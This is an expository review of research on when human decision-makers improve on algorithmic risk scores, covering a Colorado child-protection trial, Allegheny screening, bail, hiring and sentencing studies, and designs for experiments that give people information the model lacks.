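*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, where child-protection workers made decisions about real families. The workers had information that the model lacked and aims that its target did not cover. The study used injury records, which can show whether workers recognize danger that a placement score misses.

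### A trial in child protection

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the families whom callers had newly reported and chose about 30% of them to investigate. Grimon and Mills randomly selected some of the families, and the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in those families. The score came from a model much like the Allegheny one, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of placement, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance.

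For the other families, the screen showed no score and the team discussed the case as usual. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The information gap was unusually clear. The model used several hundred facts, and most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency. It received no information about the current allegation, while the team heard the full account of the call read aloud and could also look up nearly all the records that the model used. The model's advantage was that it could summarize a long history in a second.

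The target differed from the workers' aims in several ways. Foster-care placement is a proxy for harm, and it partly reflects officials' discretion. State law also requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score, and it rules out investigating allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is high. A child at high risk may also gain little from another visit. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report.

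### Measuring harm with hospital records

Hospital injury records are an independent measure of harm, unlike placements or new reports to the hotline. Hospital staff record a child's injuries whatever the agency decided, even if it never investigated the child.

Grimon and Mills therefore linked the county's files to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had connected with abuse or neglect, put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor for an untreated condition.

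| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits, such as some for asthma | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

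All six fell, though none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at that level (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so it is unlikely that families had stopped going to hospital.

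The result is encouraging but not secure. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The researchers also had not planned the comparison behind the most dramatic figure, a 60% fall in the share of children among the worst 1% on the index.

The trial detected no change in placements or repeat reports. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements, so an evaluation that relied on the model's target would have found no change whether or not there was one.

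### Better choices without following the score

The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones, when they had the score. At every score, they were almost equally likely to investigate a family with or without the tool, so a researcher who measured reliance by agreement with the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

However, the score changed which families the teams chose to investigate. Random selection made the two groups of children equally at risk on average. Among the children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score (p < 0.1), so the teams with the score were leaving out safer children. When these teams did send an investigator, the investigator found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

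The teams' discussion notes may help explain how the score improved choices that barely followed it. When the score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" and "prior" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's past and so left workers freer to think about what had changed. This fits their finding that the benefit came almost entirely from difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, with words such as "unclear" or a question mark, and did not fall in other cases.

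The notes are weak evidence about what people were thinking. The changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose the groups of words to fit their ideas about how the tool might work. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the number from that of a reminder to consider the family's history. A screen that displayed only "check the family's past" might have achieved some of the same benefit.

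### Would the score alone have done better?

The trial showed that workers did better with the score than without it. Complementarity also requires workers with the score to do better than the model alone. The trial did not test this directly, because the law would not have allowed the score alone to decide families' cases. Grimon and Mills instead used the families whose teams saw no score to estimate how the model alone would have done.

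They ranked these children by score and imagined an agency that investigated the top 30%. For many children, the team had made the same choice as this imaginary agency, so the hospital records already contained the outcome. The two kinds of disagreement required assumptions:

- *The team investigated, but the score-only agency would not have.* The researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the score, because it treats every investigation that the agency would have skipped as useless.
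- *The team did not investigate, but the score-only agency would have.* The researchers reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit *R*, though never below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits:

harm = max(recorded harm − R, lowest possible harm).

Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*. For values below one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, workers with the score did better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that workers with the score outperformed both unaided workers and the score alone, and the generous assumption about skipped investigations strengthens their case. A cautious reader could accept that the score helped workers do better and still regard the comparison with the score alone as open.

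A second analysis tests whether the teams should have deferred to the score a little more. It looks at children who had the maximum score of 20 but whom the teams chose not to investigate. When the teams worked without the tool, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When the teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the reduction). A rule forcing teams to investigate the children with the highest scores, like the one in Allegheny County, might have helped teams that could not see the score, but it would have added little for teams that could.

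The results on fairness are less precise. Teams that did not see the score were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with the same score. The tool reduced the overall gap by an estimated 13 points, with a standard error of 11. The reduction was larger and clearer among children with low scores, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in that comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by more than half, though each of these changes could be due to chance.

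An agency that followed the score alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The researchers estimate that the extra investigations would not have reduced harm to these children beyond what the teams with the score had already achieved.

### When Allegheny screeners saw the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what people do when a model malfunctions, unlike the one in Colorado, which was working properly. After Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zero incorrectly. A parent's record could therefore be left out of the calculation, and screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. The county later discovered the fault and let the researchers compare each score the screeners had seen with the correct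 one.

Screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they shifted towards families with high scores. Among cases that the corrected model would have marked for near-automatic investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners did not follow the wrong scores blindly, either. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The agency then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, but for only 15% of the others it investigated. Overestimates had less effect, except at the top of the scale. Screeners investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly marked for near-automatic investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark, although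 turning one down required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong. A family with a troubled history is often the subject of a more worrying call, so a screener who only listened to the caller would tend to agree with the correct score. Screeners could also see the missing entries by opening the administrative records themselves. Some of what looks like private knowledge was therefore information the model should have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to read such records before the tool existed, and that people trained with the tool from the start might be less able to catch its errors.

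The study uses the corrected score as its standard, which has the same imperfect target as the faulty score. The agency's decision to open a case gives some independent support because it follows a home visit, but it is still the agency's own judgement. The study is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for a broken model, but weaker evidence that they recognize dangers a working model would miss.

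De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of white children rose slightly after the tool arrived, while investigations of Black children fell slightly. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, finds that following the score alone over four years of Allegheny decisions would have made the investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

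Whether that was an improvement depends on which families the workers spared. If the score was high because officials had reported and investigated Black families too readily in the past, the workers were correcting an error in the data. But if some of those children were in danger, the decision not to investigate left them at risk. Distinguishing these cases would take something like the Colorado hospital records, because a comparison of investigation rates cannot do it.

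### Comparing judges with a model

Bail decisions seem to be a good test of human discretion because the law gives judges a narrow task, which is to release most defendants while preventing as many as possible from missing court or committing new crimes. But courts record misconduct only for defendants whom judges release, a problem known as selective labels.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of New York City judges by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, uses a method that avoids guessing what detained defendants would have done if released. The method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 80. Because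 the behaviour of all 90 after release is on record, the researchers can compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80.

In one simulation, the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Judges may have had goals that the model did not optimize, which would be omitted payoffs. They might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent violence, or tried to avoid jailing too many Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model's gains did not come at the expense of such goals. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

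This reply is strong for the goals the researchers tested, but it can't address a goal that nobody measured, such as keeping the only carer of two small children at home.

### Most bail judges did worse than the score

Those New York judges worked without the researchers' model, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who did have a risk score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

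Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an imaginary court that released the same share of defendants, but always those with the lowest scores. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who prefers to release more people is not making a mistake in prediction. To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers again used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their records show roughly how low-scoring defendants behave when released. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' release rates and misconduct rates, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

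They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the score had decided whom to release. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though the standard error of that estimate is 14 percentage points.

About 15.9% of the defendants whom the judges released missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which suggests that the defendants they detained were safer, on average, than those they released. Total misconduct would still have risen, from roughly 13 to nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

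The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the rest, and years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. The two groups also treated the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the others did worse than theirs, which suggests that the difference in performance came from how the judges used information outside the score.

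The pretrial reports contained some of that information. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. They also reacted to irrelevant news. After a hearing in which a different defendant was accused of a serious violent crime committed while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not fall. In a survey, the weaker judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, drug use and money.

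Local law forbids judges from pursuing any goal other than low misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues tested several other goals they might have had. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who predicted better also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges had not given up accuracy for fairness. A gap remains because the records count arrests, not crimes. A judge who deliberately discounted arrests in heavily policed areas could look less skilled than they were. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, since most judges also did worse than the algorithm on missed court dates, which do not depend on where the police patrol.

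Some judges probably did have other goals, but not ones that excuse the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime.

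### Hiring and sentencing

Employers have a similar problem when managers overrule a job test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test improved hiring, as measured by how long new workers stayed. Given similar applicants, managers who overruled the test more often than their peers hired workers who left sooner.

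Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, because a manager might knowingly choose someone brilliant who will leave within a year. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that managers were probably not trading length of stay for better work. This suggests that many of the exceptions were probably mistakes. But the finding concerns managers' averages, so a manager with a poor record may still have been right about a particular applicant. Output per hour also doesn't capture the value of someone who is slower but much kinder to customers.

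Sentencing is different because judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score statewide in 2002. In response, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they systematically departed from the score's recommendations, and the researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

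Part of the reason, according to an earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, is that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency was an error if judged by reoffending alone, but the judges may have considered young people less to blame, and the score did not account for blame. Stevenson and Doleac say the departures suggest that judges had other objectives.

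The judges' leniency toward young defendants did not fully offset the score's effect on them. According to The Washington Informer, the researchers found that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after Virginia adopted the score. So judges who considered youth a reason for mercy still followed the prediction some of the time. Data on reoffending cannot show whether they did so too often or too seldom.

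### When to trust an override

The Colorado child-protection trial and the bail study use different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. Grimon and Mills compared people who had a score with people who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared people who had a score with the score alone. The Colorado score appears to have helped people make better decisions than they made without it. The bail score might have helped too, even though most judges would have done better by following the score alone. Only the modelled part of the Colorado study addresses the same question as the bail study, and its result is uncertain.

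There are also good reasons to expect discretion to work better in child protection than in bail. The Colorado teams had a whole source of evidence that the score left out, the current allegation. They knew it was left out, and at the end of the trial supervisors could still correctly explain that the tool summarized only the family's history. The Allegheny screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were often guessing about what their score covered. The bail judges had much less to add. They generally decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained a few facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges weighed them wrongly.

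Working in a team may also have helped, since a colleague can object when someone overreacts to a recent tragedy. Grimon and Mills could not test this properly, because teams made every decision in their trial and team size did not vary at random.

An override is most clearly a mistake when the recorded outcome is close to the decision-maker's legitimate goal and overrides make that outcome worse. Bail decisions come closest to meeting both conditions. Hiring decisions meet them fairly well, at least where firms measure workers' output as well as how long they stay. Sentencing decisions don't meet the first condition, so a lenient sentence for a young offender who later reoffends is not by itself evidence of bad judgement.

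The best bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worst, so the number of overrides was little help in judging their quality, and a rule that discouraged overrides in general would have restrained both groups. A court could try to identify the judges whose overrides work and give them more freedom. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But even with tens of thousands of cases, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

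## How can an experiment include both gaps?

A researcher who studies real judges or screeners has to accept the information those people have and the outcomes the court or agency records. In an experiment, the researcher can choose both, but each choice adds expense, makes the study less realistic or makes the right answer less certain.

### Giving people information the model lacks

The easiest method is to withhold a recorded fact from the model and show it to participants, as in the house-price experiments. The researcher then knows exactly what the private information is and how much it improves predictions.

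Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, withheld one rating from a language model in a simulated hiring task with 752 online participants. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers' formula weighted these ratings 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively to determine who should be hired. The model recommended a decision from education and experience alone. Participants judged 20 candidates from the same two ratings, then 20 more with personality fit added. They decided on each candidate before seeing the model's recommendation and again afterwards, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

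Among participants who saw only the recommendation, final decisions were 18.2 percentage points more accurate in the rounds with personality fit. Among those who also saw the model's reasoning at length, the gain was 15.0 points. The reasoning made people agree with the model more often (81.7% of the time, compared with 77.3%), although the researchers had told everyone that the model had no information about personality fit. It also increased agreement in the first 20 rounds, but the model was usually more accurate than the participants in those rounds, so agreeing with it did no harm. The problem would not have appeared if the experiment had stopped there. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gains, but not the difference between the groups.

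Written case narratives, like those in the experiment on critical use, resemble what a screener hears more closely than a rating does. However, the researcher may not know how informative a real narrative is, and an invented one may contain clearer clues than a real call.

Experts bring knowledge that nobody could put into a narrative. But they are expensive, and the researcher cannot fully know what they know, which makes it hard to meet Hullman and colleagues' standard for calling a decision bad. Results from laypeople may not apply to experts. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might defer to a model less because they trust their own knowledge, or more if its reasoning uses the jargon of their field.

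The researcher must also decide whether to tell participants what the model lacks. Telling them tests how well they account for a gap they know about. Not telling them is closer to conditions in Allegheny County, but if they then do badly, it could mean that they didn't notice the gap or that they noticed it and failed to account for it. Telling a random half of the participants lets the researcher distinguish between these explanations.

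### Choosing what counts as right

To include a mismatched target, the researcher needs a model that predicts a proxy, and also needs a better measure of the construct to score people's decisions. Some datasets contain both the proxy and the better measure. For example, hospital records include patients' costs and their chronic conditions. Participants could use predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, and the researcher could score their choices based on illness. Such datasets are rare, and the better measure is usually imperfect too.

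Researchers can remove that uncertainty by inventing the cases and deciding what is true in each one, but the results then depend on the relationships they invented. They can avoid this dependence by linking real decisions to independent records, as the Colorado trial did with hospital visits. However, this takes years and requires access to confidential files, and the decisions may change the outcomes.

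It is safer to choose the proxy before anyone trains a model. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to pick a target for a model of how COVID-19 had affected students' grades or mental health. The target could be one of ten survey answers or two of them joined with "or", which gave 55 candidates. Software immediately trained a model on any candidate a student selected and showed what share of the positive cases the model detected.

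Students who explored freely started with relevant targets but moved towards ones that were easier to predict, and they ended up with less relevant targets than students whose software also displayed a relevance score. A language model produced the score by comparing the wording of the target with the wording of the goal. This method is crude, but its scores agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with one another. An experimenter could guard against the same shift by ranking the candidate outcomes for relevance in advance.

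### A two-by-two design

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It varies whether participants have the caller's account and whether the model predicts danger or foster-care placement. The cases are invented, so the researcher knows the danger in each. Suppose that

danger = x + z

placement = danger + b = x + z + b,

where x is the risk shown by the family's records, z is what the caller's account adds, and b is the local office's readiness to remove children whatever the danger. The three are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

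The model receives x and b but never z. Its best prediction of danger is therefore x, and its best prediction of placement is x + b. Participants know b but cannot work out x from hundreds of records, so they need the model. A random half of them also receive z. The researcher explains to all participants what the model predicts and how b affects placement, pays them for judging danger accurately, and asks for their answer before and after they see the prediction.

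The table shows the error variance (lower is better) for a person alone, the model alone, and an ideal participant who has the model's prediction.

| Caller's account | Model predicts | Error about danger: person / model / together | Error about placement: person / model / together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Danger | 2 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 2 |
| Yes | Danger | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| No | Placement | 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
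| Yes | Placement | 1 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 |

The top row is the usual laboratory task. Participants can do no better than copy the model, so any departure from its prediction is a mistake, and this group shows how much people disagree with the model without good reason. The second row recreates the earlier house example, in which adding the two pieces of information achieves complementarity. How far real participants fall short of this ideal shows how much of their private information they fail to use.

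When the model predicts placement and participants have no account of the call, they should subtract b. They are right to disagree with the model even though they have no information about the case that the model lacks. An ideal participant has half the model's error about danger but twice its error about placement.

The bottom row resembles the hotline. An ideal participant adds z, subtracts b and makes no error about danger. In predicting placement, they are only as accurate as the model, because they lose as much accuracy by ignoring the office's habits as they gain from the caller's account. A researcher who had only placement records would conclude that the best possible screener contributed nothing. Researchers can score the answers on danger to measure how well people decided, then score the same answers on placement to see what an agency with only its own records would have believed.

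The researcher can also examine why people disagreed, by estimating the weights r, p and q in

final answer − model's prediction = r·x + p·z + q·b + noise.

When disagreement is warranted, p is 1 where participants have the account, q is −1 where the model predicts placement, and r is 0 throughout. A participant who discounts every prediction by a third because a computer made it has an r of −1/3, since they also discount the useful part of the prediction. These values would let an experiment separate justified doubt from dislike of algorithms, which Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment had done.

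Comparing the four groups can show whether one gap makes the other harder to handle. For an ideal participant, the caller's account reduces the error about danger by 1 whichever outcome the model predicts. If the account helps real participants less when the model predicts placement, correcting for the wrong target may be distracting them from the call. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

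### When an invented task assumes its conclusion

The numbers in the table follow from the assumptions, so running the experiment could not confirm them. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design synthetic data to highlight the problem their method addresses, which can make the method look better than it would be in practice.

The hiring experiment shows the difference between an assumption and a finding. Chen and colleagues gave the withheld rating the largest weight, and they set the weights so that people who had the rating would be more accurate than the model and people who lacked it would be less accurate. The benefit of private information was therefore largely built in. But the formula did not require people to use the rating less after reading the model's reasoning, so that result is a finding about people.

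From the two-by-two design, a researcher would learn how much weight people gave to z and b. The researcher could make these findings more convincing by repeating the experiment with different amounts of private information and different errors in the proxy, preferably based on estimates from a real agency.

### Checking an imperfect answer key

With real cases, the researcher rarely knows the construct's true value, but can score the same decisions on several recorded outcomes, such as placements, caseworkers' findings and hospital injuries. Researchers can also use latent class analysis to estimate a hidden state, such as danger, from the pattern of several records. Its standard form assumes that, among cases with the same true state, errors in one record are unrelated to errors in another. Placements and caseworkers' findings come from the same agency, so they probably share errors, and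 agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and hospital records.

If only one outcome is available, researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong it would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose participants disagree with the model in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the records match the model's answer in 70 of these and the participant's in 30. The other 900 cases cannot affect the comparison, because the participant and the model gave the same answer.

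If the records are wrong equally often in both groups of disagreements, they would have to be wrong half the time for the person to be right as often as the model. But if all the errors fall among the 70 cases that favour the model, 20 errors are enough. Private information makes that pattern more likely, because a screener who hears about danger from a caller will tend to override the model in cases where the child is in danger but never enters care. So the records' overall error rate is not enough to judge the overrides.

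Guerdan and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis and point to an existing method for testing how much error in an outcome would overturn a finding about fairness. They also call for methods that handle several biases at once, since the same outcome may be both changed by a decision and recorded wrongly.

### Labels from experts who agree

Past decisions by experts may contain information about the construct that the recorded outcome misses. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use those decisions to correct a model's training labels, but only where experts appear to agree. Usually only one expert has judged each case, so the researchers estimate agreement indirectly:

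1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features.
2. Select cases in which it predicts a decision with near certainty, for instance at least 95%.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more, and drop cases that depend too heavily on one or a few experts. Otherwise, the habits of a single night-shift worker could pass for a consensus.
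4. Use the experts' decision as the label in the remaining selected cases, and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested this on emergency-room data with 20 simulated experts, having defined which patients truly needed priority. The corrected labels raised the AUC for identifying those patients from about 0.80 to 0.86, even when the experts were often wrong about some kinds of patient. When half the experts turned away every woman, the method still helped slightly. When all of them did, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.60, because the method treated their shared prejudice as knowledge. In that simulation, a comparison of how often each model selected men and women was a strong sign of the problem, but in real data a changed gap between groups could equally mean that the new labels had corrected an old bias.

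They then applied the method to 46,544 calls that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it introduced its tool. Among calls the county had investigated, the model with corrected labels predicted placement about as well as a model trained only on placement. It was better at identifying families whose allegations a caseworker confirmed or who were offered services. Neither model was trained on confirmation or services, so these outcomes provide a useful check. But the agency's own staff decide both, and they may share the screeners' mistakes.

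The method addresses the target gap but not the information gap. It can use only decisions that are predictable from the recorded features, so it cannot recover what screeners learned from a particular call. If an experiment used such labels as its answer key, participating experts would also score well for agreeing with their colleagues, whether or not those colleagues were right.

### Showing facts instead of a prediction

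*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes an algorithm that highlights a few facts about each case instead of giving a prediction. A person can check those facts, combine them with private information and apply them to a different goal.

The difficulty is that readers can draw different inferences about the facts that are left out. Suppose an algorithm highlights whatever is most unusual about a family and does not mention the father's criminal record. A "sophisticated" reader concludes that the record is unremarkable. A "naive" reader ignores the reason for the omission and assumes the record is typical of families with the highlighted facts. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers.

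A simulation tested the idea on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's value and the features it was not shown. With the error from showing no facts set to 1, showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 0.39, and choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 facts gave an error of 0.24, because some facts made the reader's estimate of the value worse. However, the algorithm used each home's value to choose the facts, which is impossible when the outcome is still unknown. No people took part, so the result shows what highlighting might achieve under favourable conditions.

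The theory is also incomplete for people with private information. Guo and Spiess prove that private information cannot increase a sophisticated reader's expected error, so a rule designed for sophisticated readers who have none comes with a worst-case guarantee. The proof does not cover naive readers, although Guo and Spiess recommend designing for them. They also leave differences in goals to later work. Such differences could matter at a hotline, where an algorithm that chose facts for predicting placement might omit the ones most relevant to danger. A version of the two-by-two design could test this by replacing the predictions with facts chosen to predict either placement or danger.

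### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Researchers can establish complementarity only after they know the outcomes, so a patient or regulator cannot use it to decide whether to accept today's decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it should instead count as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. They base this on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Other evidence of reliability includes whether the target is valid, whether staff have suitable training, and whether anyone monitors errors after the model changes.

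In their view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Deferring to a model that makes no errors would be perfectly reliable, even though nobody could improve on it. A poor model and a poor judge may do better together than either does alone and still do badly.

Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how large the improvement is and what it costs:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost.

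Here the reduction is measured against whichever does better alone, the person or the model, and λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose the person and model together make two fewer errors per 100 cases but need 50 extra minutes of staff time. If the institution wants at least one fewer error for every 20 extra minutes, λ is 0.05 and the net gain is 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.5, so the improvement is not worth the time.

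The account has no rule for weighing different kinds of evidence, so two regulators could agree on all the facts about a hotline and still disagree about how reliable it is.
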